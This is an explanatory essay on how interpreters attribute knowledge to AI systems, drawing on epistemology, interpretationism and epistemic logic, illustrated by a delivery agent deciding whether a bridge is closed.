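# Attributing knowledge to an AI system from its behaviour, memory, products and answers

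## What it takes for a machine to know something

Attributing knowledge to an AI system means judging from evidence that it knows a particular fact. Engineers do this when they say that a chatbot knows the capital of France, and so do researchers who ask whether a model knows that someone is testing it. The evidence comes from what the system does, any parts of its memory that people can read, the things it makes, and its answers to questions. The subject draws on epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge, and on research into how neural networks store and use facts.

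Suppose a software agent plans routes for a delivery company. The city closed North Bridge on Monday, and the agent never sends a van over it. The agent's notes include the line "avoid North Bridge", and the route map it prints for the drivers leaves the bridge out. When a dispatcher asks about the bridge, the agent answers that it is closed. The agent seems to know about the closure, but perhaps an operator typed that line a year ago because the bridge has a toll, and no news of the closure ever reached the agent. The vans would take the same roads and the map would look the same. Even the answer could be the same, since "closed" is a likely description of a bridge that the agent has a note to avoid.

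An interpreter is whoever or whatever decides, from evidence, that a system knows something. Here the interpreter is the dispatcher, but a program or another AI could do the same job. These are all outside interpreters, whereas a system that reports on its own states is an inside interpreter. The dispatcher can use four kinds of evidence: the system's behaviour, its memory, its artefacts (things it makes that leave it, like the map) and its answers to questions. If the toll story is right, all four have led to over-attribution, which means crediting a system with knowledge it does not have. The opposite mistake, under-attribution, is just as easy. The dispatcher would make it if the agent did read the city's notice on Monday morning, but the dispatcher found the year-old toll rule in a log and concluded that the agent was only following the rule.

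### Language models and agents

An agent of this kind is usually a language model combined with ordinary software. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece at a time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes activation in such networks as streaming through a series of nodes linked by adjustable "connection weights". The weights are numbers, and a large model has billions of them. Training adjusts them repeatedly until the network predicts the next piece of text well across an enormous collection of writing, and further training rewards useful answers. After that the weights normally stay fixed. Activations are the numbers the network computes while it processes a particular input, so they change with every input. The context is the text the model is processing at that moment, including its instructions, the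 conversation so far and any documents that came with the request. The network uses the weights and the context to compute a probability for each possible next piece of text. A program picks one, adds it to the context, and runs the network again.

An agent adds a second loop. A program gives the model a goal and a list of tools, such as a map service and a file of notes, and the model writes a command. The program runs the command, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. Context has a limited size and usually disappears when the job ends, so many agents save notes to files and read them later. An agent's memory, meaning whatever it stores for its own use, therefore includes weights, activations, context and notes. An interpreter can read some of these far more easily than others.

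Weights that a company trained in the spring cannot contain the news that the bridge closed on Monday, though they may well contain the bridge's toll. If the agent knows about the closure, the news came in through its context, from a source such as a traffic feed or an email from the city, and we can look for where it entered.

### Information, belief and knowing how

Plenty of things carry information without knowing anything. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, gave this idea an exact form. A signal *r* carries the information that *s* is F when

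P(*s* is F | *r*, *k*) = 1, while P(*s* is F | *k*) < 1,

where *k* is what the receiver already knows about the possibilities. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank if, given the reading, there is certain to be some. The dependence has to be lawful. If two phones happen to ring at the same moment, neither ring carries information about who is calling the other phone.

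By this definition, the toll-era note carries no information about the closure, because the same line would be in the file if the bridge were open. A note that the software writes only when the city's feed reports a closure does carry that information. What a note carries also depends on *k*. The line is news of a closure to an operator who knows that only a closure puts a bridge on the list, but not to a stranger. So a person can learn something from a note that the agent itself cannot extract from it. Dretske did not think this made information subjective, because the information a signal carries, given *k*, does not depend on whether anyone uses it.

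Dretske had arguments for requiring a probability of 1, although the requirement looks absurdly strict. One is that information has to survive copying. If the map is a 91% reliable guide to the notes, and the notes are a 91% reliable guide to the bridge, the map may be only about 83% reliable on the bridge, so information can be lost even though each link meets a 90% threshold. Another is that any lower threshold breaks the connection between information and knowledge. If someone draws a ball unseen from a bag with 94 red balls and 6 white ones, nobody knows that it is red. One objection is that hardly anything in the world has a conditional probability of 1. Dretske answered by counting only the relevant alternatives, which leaves much of the difficulty in deciding which alternatives are relevant.

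To believe something, in the philosophers' sense, is to take it to be true. This requires more than having the information, but it need not involve thinking about it at the time. Many philosophers hold that a believer stores a representation of the fact, ready for use in inference and planning. Dispositionalists, who care less about storage, hold that a believer is disposed to act as though the thing is true, for instance by relying on it in plans and showing surprise when it turns out false. (On other accounts, such as the computer scientist Allen Newell's, knowledge is something an observer ascribes to an agent to predict what it will do.) The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records a standard objection to inferring belief from behaviour, that what people do also depends on their other beliefs and on what they want. Someone who expects rain takes an umbrella only if they want to stay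 dry. Different beliefs can also produce the same behaviour. In the bridge case, believing the bridge is closed and wanting to arrive on time leads to the same detour as believing it has a toll and wanting to save money.

Knowledge also includes knowing how to do something, as opposed to knowing that something is true. An agent could be very good at getting vans across the river this week, and so know how to do it, without knowing why one crossing is no use. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued in 1949 that these are distinct kinds of knowledge. "Intellectualists" reply that knowing how to do something means knowing a fact about a way of doing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* illustrates the problem with this reply. An instructor points at a swimmer and correctly tells a pupil that this is a way the pupil could swim too. The pupil now knows that fact but may still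 be unable to swim. Intellectualists usually answer that the pupil has not grasped the fact in a practical way. One version of this answer models practical grasp on a computer program, which breaks a task into steps that the system can already execute. Critics find the notion of practical grasp obscure, or think that it assumes what it should explain.

Tacit knowledge lies in between. It shapes a performance from inside, although its owner may be unable to state it. Budding (2025) argues in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* that language models can acquire tacit knowledge. Skilled routing is therefore good evidence that a system knows how to find routes, but only weak evidence that it knows any particular fact about North Bridge.

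### Truth, belief and justification

The textbook analysis of knowledge says that a subject knows that *p* if *p* is true, the subject believes *p*, and the subject has justification for believing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) calls it "a bit of a convenient fiction" that philosophers ever widely accepted this analysis. Nearly all philosophers now agree that the three conditions together are not sufficient, because all three hold by luck in cases named after Edmund Gettier. Most still think that each condition is necessary. The three conditions make a decent list of what an interpreter would have to find out.

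Whether the agent's answer is true depends on the bridge, so the dispatcher has to check the bridge or trust someone who has. The interpreter's own mistakes can therefore lead to mistakes about what the agent knows. A dispatcher who thinks the bridge is open because of an out-of-date city map will record the agent's correct answer, that it is closed, as an error.

To attribute belief, the interpreter has to tell a settled view from a guess, because the analysis requires outright belief, which is stronger than thinking something probable. This can be hard, as a well-known example from Colin Radford (1966) shows. Albert, who is taking a quiz, thinks he knows no English history, yet he gives the right year for Queen Elizabeth's death and answers most of the other questions correctly. Radford held that Albert knows the date without believing it, and there is evidence that many ordinary speakers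 react the same way. Others reply that Albert has a tacit belief, or that such a hesitant answer does not express knowledge. A language model that answers correctly but assigns low confidence to its answer raises the same question. People also do not always attribute knowledge by first attributing belief. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase* (2026) cites Phillips and colleagues (2021), who found that attributing knowledge and attributing belief are separable capacities.

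The justification condition is the hardest to apply in the bridge case. It exists to exclude lucky guesses, like that of a man who is sure for no reason that a coin will land tails and turns out to be right. The subject need not be able to state a justification, since most people know that five plus five is ten but would struggle to defend it. Having good evidence is not enough if the belief is based on something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Ingrid, who ignores excellent evidence that a neighbourhood is dangerous and comes to believe it because a black cat crossed the street. Similarly, an agent might have the city's notice in its context but leave it unread and derive the answer "closed" entirely from the toll rule. The interpreter therefore has to find out what the answer depends on, for example by removing the notice, then the rule, then both, and asking again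 each time.

Some philosophers replace justification with reliability, requiring that the belief come from a process that mostly yields true beliefs. Dretske suggested that this better accommodates knowledge in non-human animals, which give no reasons, and the suggestion extends naturally to machines. An interpreter would then need the agent's track record. For example, a process that treats every bridge on the avoid list as closed is right about North Bridge this week but was wrong about it for most of the past year.

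An interpreter may not always need all this. "Know" arguably has a lightweight sense that requires only true belief. Someone who asks how many students know that Vienna is the capital of Austria probably just wants to count the right answers. A driver who asks whether the agent knows about the bridge may likewise care only whether it has a true belief, though a safety engineer will want much more.

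### Definitions for language models, and a survey

For years, language model researchers mostly used the lightweight sense of "know". They gave a model a sentence with a gap, such as "The capital of Germany is __", and if it filled in "Berlin", they said it knew the fact. But the same model may fill in "Hamburg" if the sentence is worded differently. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) took five definitions from philosophy, restated them for language models, and asked philosophers and computer scientists how far they agreed with each. "Believes" here means that the model gives *p* high confidence relative to the alternatives.

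| Definition | What it takes for a model to know *p* | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| True belief | *p* is true; the model believes *p* and all that follows from it, and nothing that contradicts it | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| Justified true belief | *p* is true; the model believes *p*, with a rationale that people can at least partly interpret | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
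| Knowledge as basic | the model has *p* in its "knowledge bank" | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| Intellectual virtue | *p* is true; the model believes *p*, and its cause for believing *p* aims only at truth | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Prediction | the model probably has true beliefs about *p* and about its relevant consequences | 60% disagreed | 31% agreed, 36% disagreed |

The same model can know something on one definition and not on another. Fierro and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, about platypuses. It answered that they are mammals, have fur and lay eggs, but also that mammals do not lay eggs. Those answers contradict each other, so on the first definition the model does not know that platypuses are mammals. On the prediction definition it does, because "mammals do not lay eggs" is nearly always right. It also meets the standard for justified true belief,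 because when the researchers asked for an explanation it gave correct steps, including the exception for egg-laying mammals. The first definition seems too demanding to measure anything useful, since no human believes everything that follows from what they believe, and plenty of zoologists would say in passing that mammals give birth to live young. The justification test looks too easy, because a model can pass it with a rationale written on request, and an agent with only a toll rule could write a sensible paragraph about bridge repairs.

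The virtue definition handles the bridge case best because it depends on what caused the belief, and a rule about tolls is not meant to find the truth about closures. It was also the most popular among the philosophers and tied for most popular among the computer scientists. But it is the hardest to apply. Fierro and colleagues call it an open question how to test whether a prediction comes from intellectual virtue.

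The two groups differed more sharply over whether language models currently know anything. Among philosophers, 11% said yes and 54% said no; among computer scientists, 34% said yes and 31% said no. More thought that models could know things in theory: 24% of philosophers and 55% of computer scientists. Few in either group objected in general to the idea of non-human knowledge (22% of philosophers and 7% of computer scientists), though respondents could have had animals in mind.

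The survey had only 105 respondents, all volunteers. About 53 called themselves philosophers and 38 computer scientists, so the philosophers' 11% is about six people. The wording probably affected the answers too. The statement for the first definition left out the requirement about consequences, and the word "useful" in the prediction statement may have put people off. The "knowledge bank" is also an odd rendering of the view of Timothy Williamson, who holds that knowledge can't be broken down into simpler parts, so the 84% may have been rejecting the rendering more than the view. The answers about models "now" concern the models of 2024.

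People still disagree about whether language models have human-like capacities or only match shallow patterns. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace this dispute to much older disagreements about the nature of language and cognition. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) takes the sceptical side, defending the view that a model's output can be indistinguishable from a human judgement even though the process behind it is not judgement. Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, reply to cruder versions of this scepticism. They argue that a model that predicts text may not *just* predict text, as a van Gogh is not just pigment in oil, and that odd mistakes do not show that a model has no mind, since children make them constantly. The second point helps guard against under-attribution, but neither point establishes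 that a given model knows a given fact.

*The Polite Liar* (2025) avoids this dispute by denying that models have beliefs but still assessing their outputs as claims to knowledge. A system that says "Your package arrives Tuesday" without access to tracking data has made an unjustified assertion, whatever is happening inside it. The same is true of "North Bridge is closed" if the system's only basis for saying so is the toll rule. This assessment is enough to decide how far to trust the sentence, but the dispatcher can't use it to predict what an agent will do when the bridge reopens. An agent that has been following the closure should start using the bridge again, while an agent with a toll rule will keep driving round it.

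## Theories on which an interpreter ascribes knowledge

Several philosophers and computer scientists hold that a system believes or knows whatever an interpreter would have to ascribe to it to make good sense of what it does. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) define this view, interpretationism, as the claim that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. The definition does not require consciousness or intelligence, so very simple things can qualify. Most of these theories are about belief, so an interpreter who wants to attribute knowledge in the strict sense must also check that the belief is true and has a proper basis.

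### McCarthy's thermostat

*Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (McCarthy, 1979) distinguishes whether it is legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine from whether it is useful. The ascription is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. It is useful when it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine. Nobody needs to mention beliefs to explain something as simple as a thermostat, but McCarthy maintained, partly to provoke, that ascribing them is legitimate. On the simplest account, a thermostat has three possible beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and one goal, that the room should be OK. It has no other beliefs, even about whether the heating is on. The philosopher John Searle found this ridiculous. Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) reprints his account of asking McCarthy what beliefs the thermostat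 had, to which McCarthy replied with the same three.

McCarthy's own central heating is a better example of how ascribing beliefs to a machine can be useful. The upstairs was too hot. One hypothesis was that the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was cold there, and another was that the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed the water was too cold. Both were sensible hypotheses to test, but both were wrong. A controller had tried to shut off the hot water, and a stuck valve had prevented it. McCarthy saw no reason to say that the system knew it had failed, because it had no means of registering the failure or acting on it.

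McCarthy also proposed a way to judge such ascriptions. Let B(*s*, *p*) mean that a machine believes the sentence *p* when it is in state *s*. Someone who knows a particular machine well can write down a B for it, but McCarthy thought it impossible to write a single definition that would work for every machine. The alternative was to define what makes a B a good one:

β(*W*, *M*, B): B is a good account of the beliefs of machine *M* in world *W*.

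An account B of a machine *M*'s beliefs is "good" if it ascribes the beliefs we would expect *M* to have, even if they are false. Under a good account, the beliefs include some of their own obvious consequences, are mostly consistent, and change for sensible reasons such as new observations. The machine also does what it believes will achieve its goals, and it believes what it asserts unless it has a goal that involves lying. If two accounts explain the same behaviour and internal changes, the one with fewer beliefs is better, so we ascribe no beliefs to stones.

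More than one account B may be reasonably good, so McCarthy added that a machine believes *p* in state *s* provided that B(*s*, *p*) holds for *every* reasonably good B. Suppose the dispatcher can see only the agent's routes and notes, and two good accounts fit them. On one, the agent believes that North Bridge is closed, and on the other, it believes that the bridge has a toll. The dispatcher can then credit the agent only with what the two accounts share, perhaps that vans should avoid North Bridge. This caution prevents over-attribution, but it leaves out something the agent knows if the agent did read the city's notice.

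### Newell, Dennett and the rational agent

Newell (1980), in *The Knowledge Level*, built prediction into the definition of knowledge. Newell's principle of rationality is that if an agent knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it selects that action. Knowledge is then "whatever can be ascribed to an agent" that allows an observer to compute its behaviour from this principle. (Newell knew that philosophers would call much of this belief, since it can be false.)

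The observer does not need a model of how the agent works. The observer can imagine having the agent's goals, look at the same surroundings and work out what to do. Newell thought this was why the method comes so naturally. It also makes it easy to attribute too much knowledge. On Newell's account, ascribing to an agent the knowledge in a structure such as a text or a picture means ascribing whatever the *observer* can know from it. An operator who can infer the closure from the line "avoid North Bridge" will therefore credit the agent with knowing about it too.

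Newell acknowledged the method's limits. In Frank Stockton's story "The Lady, or the Tiger?", a princess signals to her lover which of two doors to open, with a tiger behind one and a beautiful rival whom he will have to marry behind the other. A reader who knew everything the princess knows still could not tell which door she chose, because her goals conflict. Newell called the knowledge level "radically incomplete" because it cannot account for whole ranges of behaviour. The theory also implies that agents know everything that follows from what they know. Newell defended it as an approximation that is good for predicting that people can find their own bedroom but poor for predicting what they will make of a new set of axioms.

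Daniel Dennett's intentional stance is nearly the same method. We can predict what a chess computer will do from its physics or its design, but it is usually much easier to take the intentional stance and treat it as a player who wants to win. Young and West (2018), in *Exploring the Reality of the Knowledge Level*, quote Dennett's 1987 instructions. We first decide to treat the thing as a rational agent. Then we work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose, and what it ought to want. Finally, we predict that it will pursue those goals in the light of those beliefs.

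Ascribing the knowledge an agent ought to have can lead to mistakes. A routing agent ought to know about closures, so a dispatcher who takes the intentional stance will credit it with knowing about Monday's closure even if the city's traffic feed has been down since Sunday. A failed prediction would normally expose the mistake, but in the bridge case the toll rule keeps the vans off the bridge anyway, so the prediction succeeds. McCarthy largely agreed with Dennett about why people ascribe beliefs to machines, but suspected a different kind of over-attribution. McCarthy thought the chess programs of the 1970s had beliefs about particular positions but almost none about chess in general, and Dennett seemed to be ascribing more to them.

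Philosophers have since applied these theories to language models. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) concludes that all viable interpretationist theories ascribe beliefs and desires to language agents, and that many theories ascribe them to simpler systems that produce no language. It uses a distinction between pure interpretationism, some versions of which might ascribe beliefs even to a thermometer, and supplemented interpretationism, which adds further conditions. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein look for internal representations as well as dispositions to act. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman's *What Does ChatGPT Want? An Interpretationist Guide* (2025) examines the chatbot's desires, which an interpreter also needs some view of because behaviour depends on them as much as on beliefs.

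### Radical interpretation and charity

Newell's and Dennett's observers both begin with a fair idea of what the agent is for. In 1973, Donald Davidson asked how an interpreter could begin without knowing a speaker's language or beliefs, a task he called radical interpretation. The interpreter can observe which sentences the speaker holds true, and in what circumstances. But people hold a sentence true partly because of what it means and partly because of what they believe. If someone says "Es regnet" in bright sunshine, the speaker may be mistaken about the weather, or the words may mean that it is sunny.

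Davidson's interpreter starts by assuming that speakers are mostly right about their surroundings. If they almost always hold "Es regnet" true when it is raining near them, the sentence means that it is raining, and the exceptions are mistakes. The interpreter needs this assumption, called the principle of charity, because without some such assumption they could translate the sentence in any way at all and attribute every mismatch to error.

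The same reasoning applies to a machine. Suppose the delivery agent's log contains an undocumented code, K4, which the agent has written beside the names of various bridges 40 times. The bridge was closed on 38 of those occasions and had a toll on 12. The agent was therefore wrong 28 times if K4 means "has a toll" but only twice if it means "closed", so an interpreter following the principle of charity would choose "closed".

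David Lewis replied to Davidson in 1974 with a broader version of the problem, about a man called Karl. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, quotes Lewis's summary: "Given P, the facts about Karl as a physical system, solve for the rest", where the rest is Karl's beliefs, his desires and what his words mean. Davidson's interpreter can use only behaviour, while Lewis's can also use what goes on in Karl's head. Lewis's principle of charity also allows more disagreement between Karl and the interpreter. The interpreter should ascribe to Karl roughly the beliefs that would be reasonable given his history and evidence, so Karl may be wrong wherever his evidence was misleading.

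Philosophers still disagree about what a charitable interpreter should maximise. Davidson's early rule came close to maximising truth, which makes it too easy to have beliefs about things one has never come across. In a kind of case Timothy Williamson has described, someone looks at a stranger and makes several wrong guesses about her that happen to be true of another woman out of sight. An interpreter who maximises truth must say the guesses were about the second woman. The same interpreter would also say that an agent with only a toll rule believes North Bridge is closed, since that belief is true and fits the detours.

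Dennett and Lewis recommend, in different ways, that the interpreter maximise the agent's rationality. This avoids this result, because an agent that has received no news of the closure has no reason to believe in it. But the interpreter then has to find out what evidence reached the agent, which may not be clear from behaviour alone.

Williamson proposes that the interpreter maximise the subject's knowledge. Interpreting the subject as guessing about someone out of sight adds no knowledge, because such guesses could only be true by luck. Crediting the toll agent with a belief about the closure adds none either. This is probably the best of the rules for the bridge case, because it makes the interpreter ask how the agent could have known. But it can't serve as a definition of knowledge, since the interpreter must already know what would count as knowledge to maximise it.

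In an earlier book, *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), Cappelen and Dever ask what the outputs of AI systems mean, and consider maximising the *interpreter's* knowledge. On this rule, the right reading of K4 is the one from which people learn most. The rule is attractive for outputs that people use as testimony, but it is a poor guide to what the agent itself knows, because people also learn a great deal from tide gauges, which know nothing.

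### When two attributions fit equally well

"Closed" is a much better reading of K4 than "has a toll", but other readings are harder to rule out. Suppose the agent writes K4 whenever the city's feed reports a closure, and the feed was wrong on the two occasions when the bridge was open. Then "the feed reports a closure" fits all 40 entries. The agent had 38 true beliefs and two false ones about bridges on the first reading, and 40 true beliefs about the feed on the second, so an interpreter who counts true beliefs would choose the second. But the agent's goal is to get vans across the river, and beliefs about the feed are of no direct use for that. To explain the detours, an interpreter who chose the feed reading would also have to ascribe a belief that the feed is reliable. Both readings would then predict the same routes.

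W. V. Quine made the general argument in 1960. A linguist hears people say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", and either choice fits everything the people ever say if the linguist adjusts the rest of the translation to match. This problem is deeper than the one about the toll, which a record of what the agent read would solve. Indeterminacy is the claim that two different attributions could both fit all the evidence, including complete knowledge of how the system works.

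McCarthy expected such ties to be very rare and compared the interpreter to someone solving a cryptogram, who has to guess both the cipher and the message. In principle there could be many solutions. In practice people almost never find two, unless the cryptogram is very short. Claude Shannon had shown why in 1949. The length at which only one solution is likely to remain is about

*H* / *D* letters,

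where *H* is the uncertainty about the key and *D* is the redundancy of the language per letter, both in bits. A cipher that swaps each letter of the alphabet for another has 26! possible keys, or about 88 bits. English has around 3.2 bits of redundancy per letter, so about 28 letters are enough. By this analogy, one detour round North Bridge is a very short cryptogram, and a month of routes, notes and answers is a much longer one.

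I think the analogy works against ordinary rivals like the toll, but it doesn't answer Quine, who constructed the rival translations so that no amount of further text would decide between them. The analogy also assumes that there is a right solution to find. The message has one because somebody wrote the original, but whether the same is true of an agent's beliefs is the point in dispute.

How definite an attribution of knowledge can be probably depends on the task. In *Representation and Rationality*, Kirsh (1983) expected that what a system must know to perform a rigid, well-structured task would be fairly definite. Kirsh was much less hopeful about deliberation, in which almost anything might be relevant. If that is right, attributions to a route planner should be more definite than attributions to a general-purpose chatbot.

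### Chalmers's thought log

Indeterminacy becomes a practical problem if someone tries to write down everything an AI system believes. Chalmers proposes something like this, which he calls "thought logging". A thought logger would use the computational facts about an AI system, and relevant facts about its environment, to produce a running list of its propositional attitudes. A propositional attitude is an attitude, such as belief or desire, towards a proposition, for example that it is raining. In Chalmers's chess example, the log records the goal of winning, then a judgement with a credence of 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, then the goal of making that move, and then the move. The attitudes matter a great deal for safety, because if we learn only that a system is representing a war, we can't tell whether it thinks a war has begun or wants to start one.

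Chalmers avoids some of the arguments about machine minds by allowing "generalised" attitudes, which even a thermostat can have. A complete log of a system's attitudes would be infinite, because a system that believes *p* arguably also believes "*p* or *q*" for every *q*. A practical log might list only the judgements active at the time. More ambitious versions would add the system's reasons for each judgement and the mechanism that produced it. From the reasons, we could tell whether the delivery agent got "North Bridge is closed" from the city's notice or from the toll rule. Researchers already have decoders, tools that turn activations into labels or sentences, but Chalmers expects the programme to take decades.

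A 2026 conference abstract, *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, objects that there may be no unique log to recover. Incompatible sets of beliefs and desires might make equally good sense of all of an agent's behaviour and internal organisation. What appears in the log would then depend on choices the interpreter made beforehand. The abstract concludes that we must either give up interpretationism or find constraints strict enough to leave only one interpretation.

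The objection is weaker because Chalmers does not rely on interpretationism alone. Theories of what an internal state represents usually appeal to information (what the state correlates with), to use (what the state makes the system do), or to both. Chalmers grants that use alone often leaves it indeterminate what a state represents, and notes that theorists increasingly combine the two. K4 correlates slightly better with the feed than with the bridge, but its use in planning detours suggests that it represents the bridge. An engineer could test this further by having the feed report a closure while a camera shows traffic crossing the bridge. If the agent drops K4 when it receives the pictures, the code was tracking the bridge.

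If the agent has no source except the feed, the experiment is impossible, and nothing inside the agent favours either reading. There may then be no fact about which belief it has. That would be a gap in the log, but a fairly harmless one, since both readings predict the same routes. Rival logs with different *goals* would be much more worrying. The abstract gives no example of such a pair for a real system, so it is hard to say how often the problem would come up.

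### Three senses of "interpreter-relative"

Someone who says that knowledge is relative to an interpreter could be making any of three claims, and they are easy to confuse.

The weakest claim is that attributions vary with the interpreter's *evidence*. A dispatcher who has read the agent's logs and one who has not may disagree about what the agent knows. This claim is compatible with all of these theories, and it does not make knowledge any less real, since one of the dispatchers may be wrong.

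The 2026 abstract makes a stronger claim against interpretationists, which is that attributions vary with the *method*. Two people with the same evidence can reach different answers because one maximises truth and the other rationality. Maximising the interpreter's knowledge even makes the answer depend on the audience, because a dispatcher would learn more by reading K4 as "closed", while an engineer repairing the feed might learn more from the other reading. Davidson accepted that different interpretations could fit equally well, but compared them to Fahrenheit and Celsius, which record the same temperatures in different numbers. Lewis did not accept even this, and thought that if someone proved two quite different solutions for Karl were both perfect, it would only show that philosophers had missed a constraint.

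The strongest claim is that there is no fact about what a system knows apart from an interpreter. Kirsh describes this as the view that knowledge "designates nothing intrinsic in a system", but rejects it and argues that states of knowledge can be as robust as any states in science. (Philosophers of science usually call a finding robust when independent methods agree on it.) Newell also rejected the view, although he defined knowledge by what an observer can ascribe. He held that only some systems have a description in terms of knowledge and goals, just as only some electronic circuits have a description in terms of logic gates, and that which systems have one is a fact about the physical world.

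Searle distinguished intrinsic features from observer-relative ones. A banknote has a certain mass whether or not anyone is around, but it is money only because people treat it as money. Searle classed human beliefs with mass and the "beliefs" of computers with money, so on this view a computer has beliefs only in the sense that people ascribe them to it. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle argued that even running a program is observer-relative, because with enough ingenuity somebody could describe the moving molecules in a wall as running a word processor.

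Dennett had been vague about this. Newell thought that Dennett made the levels of description depend on the observer. Young and West still find Dennett's position confusing, because Dennett resists calling the intentional stance a mere way of knowing but will not fully commit to the reality of what people find by using it. Dennett's clearest answer is in "Real Patterns" (1991), where Dennett argues that a pattern in data is real if some description of the data is shorter than a point-by-point list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. Dennett's example was the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by a simple rule. McCarthy had also used it, to argue that robots living in such a grid would need to ascribe beliefs to one another. In principle, someone could build a chess computer out of Life cells. Predicting its behaviour cell by cell would take an immense calculation,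 but anyone who treats it as a chess player can guess many of its moves in seconds.

That saving does not depend on anyone's opinion. Searle's wall offers none, because the person describing it has to assign a role to every molecule after the fact and still can't predict what the wall will do next. Dennett did allow that two people might find different patterns in the same data, each with its own errors, and predict equally well. No deeper fact would then make one of them right. On this view, interpreters do not create the patterns, but they can sometimes choose between them.

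Searle could reply that this test is too easy, since three beliefs and a goal are also a short description of a thermostat. Dennett readily accepted this. He thought that the patterns only get richer, with no point at which a machine stops being like a thermostat and starts having real beliefs.

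## Formal definitions of knowledge relative to an observer

Davidson, Lewis and Dennett leave much to an interpreter's judgement, including which beliefs it would be reasonable for a machine to have. Computer scientists have defined knowledge in ways that depend less on judgement. Someone first has to specify things such as which histories are possible, what access the observer has to the machine, or how much computing the observer can do. Whether the machine knows a fact is then a mathematical question, and two people who start from the same specification should get the same answer.

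### Knowledge as truth at every possible point

Network engineers often say that once a sender receives an acknowledgement, it *knows* the data arrived and can delete its copy. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, gave this use of "knows" an exact meaning. They did not think there was a single correct definition. For some purposes a processor might know only what its database contains, and for others everything it could deduce from its information. Under their main definition, which they call view-based, a processor knows everything it could deduce.

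A run is one complete history of a system, and *R* is the set of all possible runs. A point (*r*, *t*) is a moment *t* in a run *r*. At each point a processor has a view, *v*, which is whatever it has to go on at that moment. Processor *i* knows φ if φ is true at every possible point where *i* has the same view:

K_i φ holds at (*r*, *t*) if and only if φ holds at every (*r′*, *t′*) in *R* with *v*(*i*, *r′*, *t′*) = *v*(*i*, *r*, *t*).

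The processor doesn't know φ if φ is false at even one possible point that looks the same to it as the actual point. It can't know anything false, because the actual point is always one of the points where φ must be true for the processor to know it.

Suppose the delivery agent reads a sensor on North Bridge's barrier, which is down when the bridge is closed. Today the bridge is closed, the sensor works perfectly and the reading is "down". Whether the agent knows that the bridge is closed depends on which points the modeller included:

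| Bridge | Sensor | Reading | In model 1 | In model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| open | working | "up" | yes | yes |
| closed | working | "down" | yes | yes |
| open | stuck | "down" | no | yes |
| closed | stuck | "down" | no | yes |

In model 1, the agent reads "down" only when the bridge is closed, so it knows that the bridge is closed. In model 2, the sensor can stick, so the agent could read "down" while the bridge is open, and it doesn't know that the bridge is closed. The agent, the sensor and the bridge are the same in both cases. In both models, the agent knows that the *reading* is "down". Friedman and Halpern deal with unreliable sensors this way in *Belief Revision*, taking the reading as a reliable observation and modelling the state of the world separately.

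A modeller can get *R* wrong, because the possible runs depend on assumptions about the system and its surroundings. If sensors of this make do stick, model 1 rests on a false assumption. But someone could also object that model 2 leaves out the possibility that a hacker faked the reading. The definition ignores how unlikely that is, so including one such run is enough to remove the agent's knowledge, even if its sensor never sticks. Dretske had the same difficulty deciding which alternatives are relevant.

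The modeller also decides what counts as the agent's view. Suppose the agent read the city's notice on Monday, wrote "avoid North Bridge" in its notes and then lost its context. If its view is its complete history, it still knows about the closure on Friday. If its view is only what its memory now holds, it doesn't, because a rule about tolls could have left the same note there. Halpern and Moses often use the complete history to prove that something is impossible, because if processors can't perform an action with that much knowledge, they can't perform it with less. To predict what the agent will do on Friday, a modeller should use its present memory. At the other extreme, a processor could have the same view at every point. It would still know whatever is true throughout the system. For example, if every run contains a river, the processor knows about the river even if it never receives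 any input.

### Knowing what the agent knows

The dispatcher also has a view, which usually leaves out much of what happens inside the agent. For the interpreter I to know that the agent A knows φ, written K_I K_A φ, A must know φ at every point that looks the same to I as the current one.

Suppose the agent has read the city's notice, so K_A φ is true. The dispatcher drove past the bridge and saw that it was closed, so K_I φ is also true. But the dispatcher can see only the agent's routes. At another point that the dispatcher can't rule out, the bridge is closed, but the agent has only a toll rule and takes the same routes. K_A φ is false there, so K_I K_A φ is false. The dispatcher doesn't know that the agent is ignorant either, and should suspend judgement until they have seen further evidence, such as a log of the agent's incoming mail.

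Since K_A φ implies φ, anyone who knows K_A φ also knows φ. This limits what an interpreter can know about a system that knows more than they do. The dispatcher can't know that the agent knows the bridge is closed without also knowing that it is closed. But they can know that the agent knows *whether* it is closed, perhaps because they have checked that the agent is reading a sensor that cannot fail. When a system has found out something new, this may be all an interpreter can establish at first.

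Halpern and Moses use an old puzzle to show that nested knowledge can change what people do. In a group of children, only Alice and Bob have mud on their foreheads. Each child can see the others' foreheads but not their own. Their father announces that at least one child is muddy, then repeatedly asks whether anyone can prove that they are muddy. Everyone says no the first time, but Alice and Bob say yes the second time. Alice reasons that if she were clean, Bob would have seen no mud and would have said yes the first time. Bob reasons the same way about Alice. With *k* muddy children, all the muddy children say yes at the *k*th question.

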